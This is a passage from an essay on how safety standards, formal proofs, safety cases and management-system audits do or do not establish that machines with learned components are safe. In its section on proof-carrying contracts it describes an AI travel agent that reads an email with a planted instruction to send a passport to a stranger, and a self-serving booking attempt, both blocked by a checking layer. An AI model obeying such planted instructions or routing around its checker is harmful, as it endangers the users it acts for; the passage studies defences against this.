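Machine builders have used derivations of this kind for a long time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard numbered ISO 13855, covers where to place light curtains, laser scanners, pressure-sensitive mats and other safeguards around a dangerous machine. Its main clause requires a position from which the safeguard detects a person approaching the danger in time for the machine to stop or otherwise become safe. It then supplies formulae for the distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the general one:

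S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance between the safeguard and the danger. K is a person's approach speed, which is 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. T is the time from when the safeguard reacts until the danger ends. If engineers measure T instead of calculating it, they use the highest of ten measurements. DDS is how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before it reacts, and Z is an allowance for supplementary factors.

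For example, a scanner might guard the floor in front of a press that takes 0.5 s to stop, with a DDS of 850 mm and a Z of 100 mm. A walking person covers 800 mm while the press stops, so the edge of the scanner's zone has to be at least 1,750 mm from the press. If she crosses that edge at walking speed or slower, the press will stop before any part of her reaches it. An assessor can check the installation with a stopwatch and a tape measure, without anyone walking towards the press.

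The ISO standard has a clause on the assumptions behind this result, and its method includes a step where the user confirms that the application falls within them. The distances are for people aged 14 and over, and the standard does not cover running, jumping or falling. A note describes the approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", so K reflects how fast people usually move rather than the fastest they can move. An annex explains the formulae and the values in them. That annex is informative, meaning that it imposes no requirements, whereas the annex on time factors is normative and does. If a separate standard covers the machine, the distances in that standard take precedence, so a buyer has to know which standard the assessor used.

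The 2024 edition also added distances for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction. It defines speed and separation control as a safety function that changes the machine's speed or path to keep it far enough from people. For example, a vehicle might slow down when its scanner detects someone 3.5 m away.

The formulae start from the moment the safeguard reacts, so they apply only if it detects the person. The standard defines the detection zone as the area where the device detects a specified test piece, such as a cylinder. Engineers have to assume that a person is at least as easy to detect as the test piece. This is plausible for a laser scanner, because the beam reflects off a trouser leg much as it does off a cylinder. Whether a learned camera detector will react to a person at all is an open question, and no value of S protects anyone it misses.

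### A conventional component around a learned one

Developers can sometimes arrange a system so that its safety doesn't depend on what the learned part does. Suppose the vehicle also has a learned planner that chooses its route and speed. A short hand-written program, the limiter, sits between the planner and the motors. It caps speed commands at 2 m/s and applies the brakes when the scanner detects a person at 1.5 m, whatever the planner commands. The derivation of Property A relies on no facts about the planner, so it holds for every planner, including an untested one.

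Machine learning researchers call such a component a shield. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that rewards and penalties during training can encourage a model to keep a rule but do not guarantee that it will do so on future inputs, whereas a shield is a separate layer that can check, change or reject each action before it happens. They add that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment.

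A standard could require this arrangement, which is an internal attribute of the product that an inspector can check from the design. The inspector would have to establish that no command from the planner can bypass the limiter, switch off the scanner or delay the brakes. If the two programs share a processor and the planner delays the limiter by 0.1 s, the vehicle travels another 0.2 m and stops after 1.6 m, which is too far. The UK rule for air traffic control addresses the same danger by forbidding other software from interfering with safety software.

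ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI systems, describes designs in which a conventional function supervises a learned one. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so a developer cannot be certified as conforming to it. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements.

The arrangement works for the planner because the scanner already supplies the information that the limiter needs. It doesn't work for the camera detector, because if the detector misses someone whom the scanner cannot see, the limiter has no information that a person is there. Developers can still make the system rely less on the detector. With the braking figures above, a vehicle at 0.75 m/s stops in about 0.3 m, so the limiter could hold it to that speed beside any stack that might hide a person. This protects someone who is more than 0.3 m from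 the vehicle when the scanner detects them, but it slows the vehicle in the aisles with the most boxes.

Hand-written rules can also go wrong if they rely on the output of a learned component. Marra and colleagues discuss a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. Because the car has to stop for both, the model may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still pass a check that the car stops. If developers then reuse the model in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights, the vehicle can treat pedestrians as something it is allowed to drive through. The model met the formal rule throughout, but the people who wrote the rule had assumed that "pedestrian" meant the same thing in the model as in the rule.

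### Standards for mathematical proof

Engineers can also prove that a program has a property by reasoning about its code or design for all inputs at once, so they don't need to rely on a sample of inputs. But a standard that covers proofs does not always require one, and it often does not specify what to prove.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out how aviation developers can use proof to meet objectives that other teams meet through reviews and tests. It applies to teams that choose formal methods, and other teams can still conform to DO-178C. The team proves properties taken from the software's requirements. If the requirements specify braking at 1.2 m when the vehicle needs 1.4 m to stop, a correct proof would show that the software brakes at 1.2 m, which is too late.

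The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, requires formal verification of the design at EAL7, its highest assurance level. Evaluators check each product against its security target, a document that states the security claims for that product. The assurance level therefore indicates how rigorous the evaluation was, but not which claims were evaluated. Graydon and Holloway note that some critics think the scheme has had little impact on measures such as the number of known vulnerabilities. This criticism is weak evidence about formal proof because it concerns the whole scheme, in which EAL7 products are rare.

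For neural networks there is ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), whose subtitle is *Methodology for the use of formal methods*. It concerns proofs of robustness. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness: small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. For a network f, an input x and a limit ε on the size of the change, the claim is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

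The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ stands for the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers use other measures of size as well.

A toy detector with two pixels shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Let a and b be the brightness of the pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector computes 2a − b − 0.5 and reports a person if the result is above zero. For an image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the result is 0.3, so it reports a person. Suppose each pixel can change by up to 0.05. The result is lowest when a falls to 0.55 and b rises to 0.45. That result is 0.15, which is still above zero, so the detector reports a person for every image in that range. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the lowest result is −0.3, so the detector no longer reports a person for every image in the range.

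A real network has many layers, and a verifier can carry such ranges from one layer to the next. The ranges tend to widen along the way, sometimes so much that the verifier fails to prove a true claim.

Proving local robustness does not prove most of what a warehouse worker cares about. The formula compares the network's answer on x′ with its answer on x, but does not require the answer on x to be right. A detector that reports "no person" for every image is perfectly robust but as useless as Davenport's test that always answers "no cancer". Developers can also require the answer on x to be correct, but they then depend on somebody having labelled that image correctly.

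The proof also covers only small changes to one image. Suppose each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255 and may change by up to 8. Each pixel can then take about 17 values, which allows far more images than anyone could test, though they all look the same to a human eye. If the worker in the photograph steps to the left or puts on dark overalls, many pixels change by more than 8 and the proof no longer applies. Developers can repeat the proof for 10,000 photographs and still have no proof for the next one, and the number of proved photographs does not measure the miss rate. A proof about the network also does not cover a dirty lens or a camera mounted too low.

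Many published robustness figures are test results, not proofs. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable record that ties each safety claim to one exact version of a model. His example is a figure of 0.85 for accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of programs that search for small changes that fool a model. The record clearly states the conditions of the claim, including the model type, the test image set and the size of the permitted changes (ε). But the figure measures accuracy against only one set of attacks, and a better attack might lower it, whereas a correct proof for an image holds against every attack within ε.

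### Contracts that an agent must prove it keeps

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of when meeting a formal requirement implies safety in the world. It presents a system for AI agents, programs that book services or make payments for people, in which the agent must prove before each action that the action keeps the terms of a contract. A program called the Airlock determines what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and performs the action only if the proof is correct. The Airlock checks every action the agent requests, whereas an assessor who certifies a product examines it once.

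In the running example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000 including fees, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the designated consulate. The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating. The statement it has to prove is false, so no proof passes and the booking is blocked. Later the agent reads an email with a planted instruction to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that action as well. The Airlock only checks proofs, so it does not have to recognise greed or fraud.

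Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold throughout, even for a hostile agent, provided that certain assumptions about the system are true. But the clauses concern the Airlock's records, and the family cares about its money. Two further conditions connect them. Fidelity means that the records remain a valid description of the world while the system runs. Adequacy means that whenever the records describe the world and satisfy the clauses, the world is safe in the sense that the parties intended. For a state of the world w and a set of records s, adequacy is:

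(s describes w) and (s satisfies the clauses) ⇒ w is safe

In the budget example, the records list the most that each booking can cost. If actual spending never exceeds the recorded total, and the recorded total never exceeds €2,000, then actual spending never exceeds €2,000. Suppose the records show €1,900 and a hotel charges an extra €200 that the model of the booking tool did not allow for. The records still satisfy the clause, but fidelity has failed because the family has paid €2,100. If the parties had forgotten to include a clause about the passport, it could end up with a stranger even if the records were accurate, which would be a failure of adequacy.

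This is Zave and Jackson's condition again, and Ciliberto and colleagues cite them for it. A proof connects a system to a model of the system, but it cannot connect that model to the world. People have to establish that link by other means, and must also decide whether their definition of "safe" expresses what they want. The hotel clause shows how much this can matter. An expert, which may be an AI model with a fixed prompt, rates each hotel, and the contract treats its verdict as the truth. The agent proves that the hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the family will like it.

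Their treatment of time also applies to certificates. If a hotel confirms a booking on Monday and cancels it on Tuesday, a record that the hotel confirmed it on Monday stays true, but a record that the booking is confirmed becomes false unless the system tracks cancellations. Similarly, "the vehicle stopped within 1.4 m in the March test" stays true, while "the vehicle stops within 1.4 m" stays true only while someone maintains the brakes.

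The guarantee also requires that the agent can act only through the Airlock. An agent with its own access to the mailbox could send the passport without proving anything. The parties therefore have to trust the isolation, the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the models of the tools, but not the agent. As with the limiter on the warehouse vehicle, engineers do not need to examine the learned part because they have enclosed it in parts that they can examine. The paper is an early version and covers a single agent under a single contract. Its safety theorem holds only under certain conditions, which someone has to check separately for each deployed system.

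### Whether such guarantees are trivial

Graydon and Holloway deny that conformity can entail a non-trivial safety claim. Property A is a counterexample, but a sceptic can reply that the inference to it is trivial, because a drafter can guarantee any property by requiring it. If a standard requires that a vehicle never hit anyone, every conforming vehicle is safe by definition, but an assessor would not know how to check whether a vehicle conforms.

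For Property A, drafters could choose among at least three requirements, and the assessor's job is different for each.

| Requirement | Does Property A follow? | What the assessor must establish |
|---|---|---|
| The team shall review the braking design | No | The team held a review |
| Speed, reaction time and deceleration shall be within set limits | Yes, by the stopping-distance formula, under stated assumptions | Three measurements are within their limits |
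| The vehicle shall stop before touching a stationary person whom the scanner detects at 1.5 m | Yes, immediately | The property itself, for every permitted speed, load and floor |

The sceptic is right about the requirement in the last row. It states a guarantee, but all the work falls to whoever has to show that the vehicle meets it. Testing ten speeds, ten loads and ten floors means trying 1,000 combinations, and someone still has to argue that the vehicle meets the requirement at the speeds and loads in between.

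The three limits are different because none of them is stated in terms of a stopping distance or a collision, and it takes physics to derive Property A from them. They also save work. Top speed and reaction time each need one investigation, and the assessor can test the brakes under the conditions that strain them most. The formula then covers every combination. This works because engineers understand how speed, reaction time and braking produce a stopping distance. The same is true of ISO 13855. Its main clause comes close to restating the property, but the formulae after it make the clause possible to check.

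*Proof-Carrying Contracts* shows that a requirement close to the property can be useful if someone other than the drafter can do the extra work and the result is easy to check. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that anyone can state that a car must not crash, but identifying in advance every situation in which braking, accelerating or steering leads to a crash is much harder. A drafter who writes detailed rules for drivers has to do that analysis. In the paper's system, the parties state what must hold, and the agent has to find a proof that each action complies. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking it is comparatively easy, so the parties don't need to trust whoever found it.

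Drafters have no formula that derives the camera detector's miss rate from a few simpler measurements. Developers have no short proof to give the assessor, because nobody can define "a person whom the scanner cannot see" in terms of pixels precisely enough to prove anything about all such people. A standard can require fewer than 1 miss in 10,000, and Property B then follows from conformity, but the assessor would still have to find out how often the detector misses people. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, leaves much of this work to the developer, who has to argue that the individual product is safe.

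## The view that each product needs its own safety case

When drafters cannot establish a safety property from a few measurements, they can require each developer to argue that its product has that property. UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, does this for driverless vehicles. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the technical drafting, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*: "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case."

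His reason was that in 2020 the industry had not settled on a set of sensors or a way to test them, so limits written for one design would not have fitted the next. UL 4600 lets a company build its vehicle however it likes, but the company has to follow the standard's rules when it explains why the vehicle is safe.

Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction in the UK to 1965, in the nuclear industry. UK regulations of 1992 required them for offshore installations.

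### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, evidence such as test reports or measurements, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the argument as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating. Whoever writes the safety case also records the assumptions and the context (which system is doing what, and where). If a claim is too broad to support directly, they split it into sub-claims and argue that together these establish it.

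The warehouse company might start with the claim that one named version of its vehicle is acceptably safe to carry pallets in one named building while people work there. The context would cover the floors, the lighting, the shifts and the top speed. The company also has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. Suppose it chooses at most one collision with a person in ten years.

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumptions |
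|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops before touching a stationary person whom the scanner detects at 1.5 m | The stopping-distance formula | Measured speed, reaction time and braking | Dry, level floors and maintained brakes |
| The camera detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 people whom the scanner cannot see | The test encounters resemble those in the building | Test report for this version of the detector | Clothing, lighting and stacking stay the same |
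| A miss by the camera hardly ever leads to a collision | Beside tall stacks the vehicle keeps to 0.75 m/s, so it stops within about 0.3 m once the scanner detects the person | Speed logs and braking tests | People step out more than 0.3 m ahead of the vehicle |
| The company has found the important ways the vehicle could hurt someone | Several people searched independently, using different methods | Hazard log and near-miss reports | The work in the building stays the same |

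The first two rows are Properties A and B. The third row is needed because Property B is not enough to support the top claim. If the vehicle meets 200 hidden people a day, a detector that misses 1 in 10,000 will miss someone about every 50 days, or about 73 times in ten years. The company therefore has to argue that no more than one of those misses ends in a collision. Someone who looked only at the detector's certificate would probably not have done this calculation.

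The layout also shows what to redo after a change. If the company retrains the detector, the test report in the second row no longer describes the detector in use, but the braking measurements are still valid.

Many authors draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses arrows to connect claims, strategies and evidence in a diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

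### Citing a standard as evidence

A company could shorten its safety case by citing "the braking system conforms to standard X" as evidence. Koopman, Kane and Black argued in 2019 that this supports a safety claim only if the company also gives evidence that the standard is adequate, meaning that it suits the kind of product, covers the function in question and requires enough rigour for the risk. For a public standard, that evidence could include expert consensus, public scrutiny, a record of effectiveness and a history of revisions after accidents.

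They mainly criticized the software safety guidelines that some car makers wrote for internal use, which outsiders cannot examine. But they applied the same test to public rules. Passenger vehicles sold in the United States must comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which concentrate on mechanical and electrical matters and cover electronics only at a high level. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that the software is safe, even though the standards are public, long established and legally binding.

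Showing that a standard is adequate is harder for some standards than for others. It is fairly easy for ISO 13855, which covers the positioning of safeguards, because the standard gives its formulae. For a standard made up of process requirements, whoever writes the safety case has to find the reasons that the standard leaves out, as Holloway and Graydon did for DO-178C.

### What UL 4600 makes developers argue

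UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, and its third edition added driverless trucks in 2023. The safety case must cover the "item", meaning the vehicle and anything else its safety relies on, such as maintenance or roadside infrastructure. Each clause states a requirement, followed by prompts graded mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. The first edition is 281 pages long, and its prompts include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tire treads on fresh black asphalt.

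Koopman calls this a list of "Did you think of that?" items, and developers need to address only those that matter for their vehicle. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel that approved the standard, told Mobility Engineering that nobody can pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

Some clauses do specify the evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites one from the draft the panel voted on. A developer who claims that a vehicle perceives its surroundings acceptably well must support the claim with at least the rates of missed objects and of "ghost" objects that are not there. The warehouse company would thus have to report how often its detector misses people, whether 1 time in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and argue that this rate is acceptable.

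Work on the safety case continues after release. Slides from Edge Case Research, which developed the standard with Underwriters Laboratories, describe safety performance indicators (Fratrik and Nneji, 2020). These measurements show whether the vehicle behaves safely and whether the assumptions in the case are true. The warehouse company could count how often the scanner detects someone the camera should already have reported. If that number rises in November, the assumption about clothing may have failed because people have started wearing winter coats.

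### What the assessors check

UL 4600 calls for two assessments. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. An independent assessor then mainly checks whether the case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its support, according to Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor may be a company employee, though Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm.

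The division of labour is a little surprising, because the people best placed to judge whether the test encounters resemble the warehouse are on the team that wants to ship the vehicle, while the independent reader concentrates on the form of the case. Underwriters Laboratories' *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), the first edition, likewise states that assessments emphasise a "reasonably complete and well formed" case. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the third edition, calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

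Outsiders learn even less, because the assessment report states how far the company conformed to the standard but does not disclose the safety case. A company that conforms receives no special certificate and may choose not to announce its conformity. If the independent assessor is an employee of the company, the result is not a certificate in ISO/IEC's sense, because no third party issued it.

### Why there is no pass mark

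According to UL, the standard sets no performance criteria, pass/fail criteria for safety or acceptable level of risk. This follows from leaving the design open. A maximum miss rate for cameras would not apply to a vehicle without cameras, and a rate that is tolerable for a slow vehicle in an empty yard could be disastrous on a motorway.

A drawback of this approach is that the developer sets the safety target. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that UL 4600 defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the case decides what "safe" means. One warehouse company could argue for at most one collision in ten years and its competitor for at most one a year, and both could conform to the standard if they argue well.

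When UL 4600 came out, Underwriters Laboratories said in a statement printed by The Robot Report, "Conformance with this standard is not a guarantee of a safe automated vehicle." It added that conformity promotes more rigorous engineering, and that it expected people to use UL 4600 with other standards and test methods.

A developer can also leave a kind of harm out of the definition. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in the road when they met a situation they could not handle. Stopping lowers the risk of a crash, but a stopped car can block a fire engine, and the city's fire department reported 74 incidents of interference. Nobody definitively showed that any of them had harmed a person. A safety case that counted only crashes could have been sound and still missed this problem. Koopman and Widen also describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another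 vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her, and then dragged her as it pulled over. The company tried to portray this as a freak event, but it is not hard to think of asking where a pedestrian is after the car hits her.

UL 4600 is voluntary, but lawmakers have taken up the same approach. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), calls the safety case its "center of gravity". The draft required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but set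 no quantitative limits. It gave regulators a bigger role than UL 4600 does, because authorities would evaluate the evidence and could demand further tests. In the United States, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to make a safety case available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

### AMLAS and the learned component

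Researchers at the University of York, Habli among them, published a method in 2021 for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. They called it AMLAS, for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages, and each ends in a piece of argument with evidence attached. For the camera detector, they would run roughly like this:

| Stage | What the team does | Evidence it produces |
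|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Takes the detector's safety requirements from the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle | Descriptions of the vehicle, the warehouse and the detector's role, with the requirements allocated to it |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable requirements, such as a miss rate over a stated range of lighting | The requirements and the results of validating them |
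| 3. Data management | Specifies what the images must cover, then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Data requirements and their justification, the data, a log of how the team obtained it, and validation results |
| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Tests the selected model on data that the developers did not use | Verification results and a log of how the team obtained them |
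| 6. Model deployment | Installs the model on the vehicle and checks how the vehicle copes with its errors | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

The team should catch the detector's reliance on orange vests in stage 3. AMLAS calls for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and a dataset without dark overalls is incomplete if the night shift wears them. But the team will notice the gap only if somebody mentioned the night shift when describing the warehouse in stage 1. If nobody did, the verification images will probably lack overalls too, and the detector will pass.

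AMLAS comes closer to establishing Property B than UL 4600 does. A team that writes "fewer than 1 miss in 10,000" in stage 2 has to produce evidence in stage 5 that this target is met, though working out how many encounters the test needs is hard. But AMLAS does not prescribe the figure, so another team could complete all six stages with a target of 1 in 100.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and DNV-RP-0671

Car makers already had two safety standards that apply to a learned detector. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, and Koopman and Widen observe that it implicitly treats a system that perfectly implements its design intent as safe. A detector can miss someone in dark overalls while all its hardware and code work as designed, so the miss may not count as a malfunction. ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering hazards from incomplete specifications and the technical limits of sensors and algorithms.

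ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It sets out a safety lifecycle for the AI system, from requirements and data through testing to monitoring in use, and calls for an assurance argument that the system meets its safety requirements. The developer derives those requirements from the vehicle's own safety analysis. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard.

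DNV-RP-0671 (2023) is a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems in any industry, published by DNV, a Norwegian assurance company best known for classifying ships. Assurance under it begins with identifying who has a stake in the system and which claims they need to rely on, followed by gathering evidence for those claims. The claims may concern safety or something else, such as reliability, so a reader has to check which ones the assessor examined.

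| Document | What a reader learns if a product conforms |
|---|---|
| UL 4600 | The developer has a safety case that covers the required topics, and an independent assessor found it reasonably complete and traceable |
| AMLAS | The learned component has safety requirements that come from the hazards of the larger system, with test evidence for this trained version |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer ran a safety lifecycle for the vehicle's AI and has an assurance argument that connects to the wider vehicle safety work |
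| DNV-RP-0671 | Someone stated the claims that stakeholders need and collected evidence for them |

To find out whether the warehouse detector has Property B, a buyer would always have to open the file and look for the figure, the test and the conditions.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected to the approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that people who must argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead, since that is how they find hazards.

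The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. The case had become paperwork to support that assumption.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that a good one includes the search for hazards that Leveson wants. UL 4600's prompts make authors consider hazards they would rather not think about, and its performance indicators can provide evidence against the case after release. I think this reply only partly succeeds for UL 4600, because its prompts list hazards that somebody has already thought of and its independent assessor mainly checks completeness and traceability.

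A company could also pay outsiders to write an opposing "risk case". Some researchers have proposed that reviewers read it alongside the safety case, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the inventors of the risk case meant it to replace safety cases, and that the UK Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

Since 2024, researchers have sketched safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work borrows the name from older industries but leaves out much of the method. The work cites aviation and nuclear power to justify using safety cases, but that justification fails unless it also adopts those industries' techniques.

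Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In aviation, engineers start the safety case early in development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An engine is safe to use because of a long series of design decisions, and firing birds at it is one check among many. AI safety cases are mostly written at the point of release and rest on testers having looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. One influential framework counts a hazard only if it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they ask who decided that.

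*A Structured Approach* offers a partial defence. It points out that developers of large models discover many capabilities only after training, so nobody could have listed the matching hazards at the design stage. A company that builds on somebody else's model may not even control when the model changes. Safety assessments therefore have to rely more on testing than they do for an engine. But a developer who trains its own model should still record why it chose the data and the training method, which is most of what the critics are asking for.

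Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made the more basic objection that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing what safety engineers call "paper safety". They may be right about what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt is worried about what companies will write under pressure to release a product, and even experienced organisations produced paper safety for the Nimrod.

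### Judging whether an argument is sound

An assessor can check fairly mechanically that every claim in the warehouse case has an argument and every argument has evidence, but judging whether the evidence is good enough requires knowledge of the building. Although "The test encounters resemble those in the building" is a well-formed argument, to judge it she would need to know details such as what people wear there at three in the morning.

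A long safety case is hard to judge even if each step looks convincing. Suppose a case needs 20 sub-claims to be true and the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, her confidence that all 20 are true should be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Sub-claims in a real case are rarely independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and she usually lacks the data to calculate it.

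Advocates can fairly say that the same doubts exist without a safety case, but nobody has written them down. A critic who reads the warehouse table can find the assumption about clothing and ask whether it holds on the night shift. But UL 4600 lets the company keep the case private, so she may never see the table.

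## What ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the EU's presumption of conformity establish

A company can keep a safety case private, but it can show every customer its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which is a third party's statement about how it manages AI. The EU also presumes that companies following some standards comply with parts of the AI Act until somebody shows otherwise. A warehouse worker can't learn from either the certificate or the presumption alone how often the camera detector misses people, though both may make it more likely that someone at the company knows.

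### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in Clauses 4 to 10. A company has to work out whom its AI affects and what its management system will cover (Clause 4), put managers in charge (5), assess risks and set objectives (6), provide competent people and keep records (7), carry out its plans (8), audit and review the results (9), and correct what went wrong (10). In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici of Ben Gurion University broke these clauses into 159 obligations and wrote one audit question for each. When they applied the questions to an invented robot company, 127 of the answers concerned the company's governance as a whole, and only 32 concerned a particular part of the robots or their operation, such as perception or human supervision.

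Annex A adds 38 reference controls, which are measures for reducing risk, covering areas such as data quality, testing and suppliers. The company doesn't have to adopt all of them. It chooses controls based on its own risk assessment, compares them with the annex, and records in a Statement of Applicability which ones it uses and why it left out the rest. One control covers verification and validation, but the company writes the criteria, so it sets its own maximum miss rate, as it would under AMLAS.

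The company also sets the scope of the management system that auditors will examine. In an example from Surve and colleagues, an invented company called Meridian Robotics leaves its fleet communication network out of scope, although that network carries the stop messages to the robots. A careful auditor might object, but a customer who sees only the certificate's first line would not know to ask about the exclusion. She should therefore read the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability before drawing any conclusion about the vehicle.

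### What auditors look at

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for management-system certifiers. Under that rulebook, auditors first check whether the company is ready, mainly from its documents, and then examine whether it does what the documents describe. The company must correct any major nonconformity they find before it can receive the certificate. Auditors return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years.

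Auditors cannot read everything, so they sample. Suppose a company runs 40 AI systems and the auditors examine the records of five chosen at random. If the team behind one of the 40 never reviewed its training data, the chance that the sample includes that system is 5 in 40, or 12.5%. If the auditors examine five systems they haven't yet seen at each of the next two annual audits, the chance rises to 37.5% over the three audits. Auditors do better when they know which systems are riskiest and start there. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that because any audit relies on sampling, it does not guarantee full conformity.

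The same rulebook forbids a certified company to imply on its packaging that the product itself is certified. The rules behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore rule out the inference a warehouse manager is most likely to make from it, which is that the product is certified. Even for a system in the sample, the auditor typically reads the record of a detector test and asks who approved it, but does not rerun the test.

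### The case for certifying the organisation

Defenders of management-system certification can answer that a test report on the detector goes out of date whenever the company retrains the detector. The company remains from one version to the next, so it makes sense to ask whether it notices and corrects faults.

Suppose the vehicle nearly hits a worker in dark overalls one night. In a company where Clauses 9 and 10 work as intended, the shift supervisor reports the near miss, an engineer traces it to the missing images, and the team adds images of workers in overalls to the training set and to the tests for every later version. In a badly run company, the supervisor has nobody to tell, so the engineers retrain the detector the next month on the same images of orange vests, and it passes the same tests.

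This is a good argument for wanting suppliers to have a management system, and no single product test can replace the process it describes. It is a weaker argument about any one vehicle, because the correction starts only after somebody notices a fault. For a detector that misses people, the first sign of a fault may be an injury. The company will notice faults sooner if it monitors the detector closely in use, but Meridian shows that a company can satisfy most of the standard's obligations with very little monitoring.

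### Adding a technical diagnosis to an audit finding

CEDAR-42001 is designed to get more engineering information out of an audit without changing its verdict. In the first stage, an assessor answers the 159 questions from the company's evidence, and 26 rules turn each answer into a finding: conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity, major nonconformity or not assessed.

In the second stage, the assessor assigns each finding to the company's governance or to one of seven layers of the machine and its operation, from the motors and brakes up to the human supervisors. She then scores the practice from 0 to 4 on how well the company can trace it, carry it out, monitor it, improve it and coordinate it across layers. The software sets a target level, which is higher where a failure could do more harm, and recommends an action. If a practice conforms but falls short of its target,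 the software recommends strengthening it, which an ordinary list of nonconformities would not do.

Meridian makes autonomous mobile robots, so it resembles the warehouse company. Its conventional safety work is good. It has an independent emergency stop and has validated its stopping distances. Its handling of AI is poorer. Nobody monitors the models' performance in service, and the company has not fully checked a perception model bought from a supplier. Of the 159 findings, 143 were conformities, 8 were minor nonconformities, 7 were major nonconformities and 1 was an opportunity for improvement.

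Surve and colleagues called a conforming practice "high assurance" if its average score for monitoring, improvement and coordination was at least 2.5 out of 4. Only 49 of the 143 conforming practices (34%) met this definition. Under four other definitions, the share ranged from 22% to 46%. Practices on sensing and perception averaged 0.8 for monitoring.

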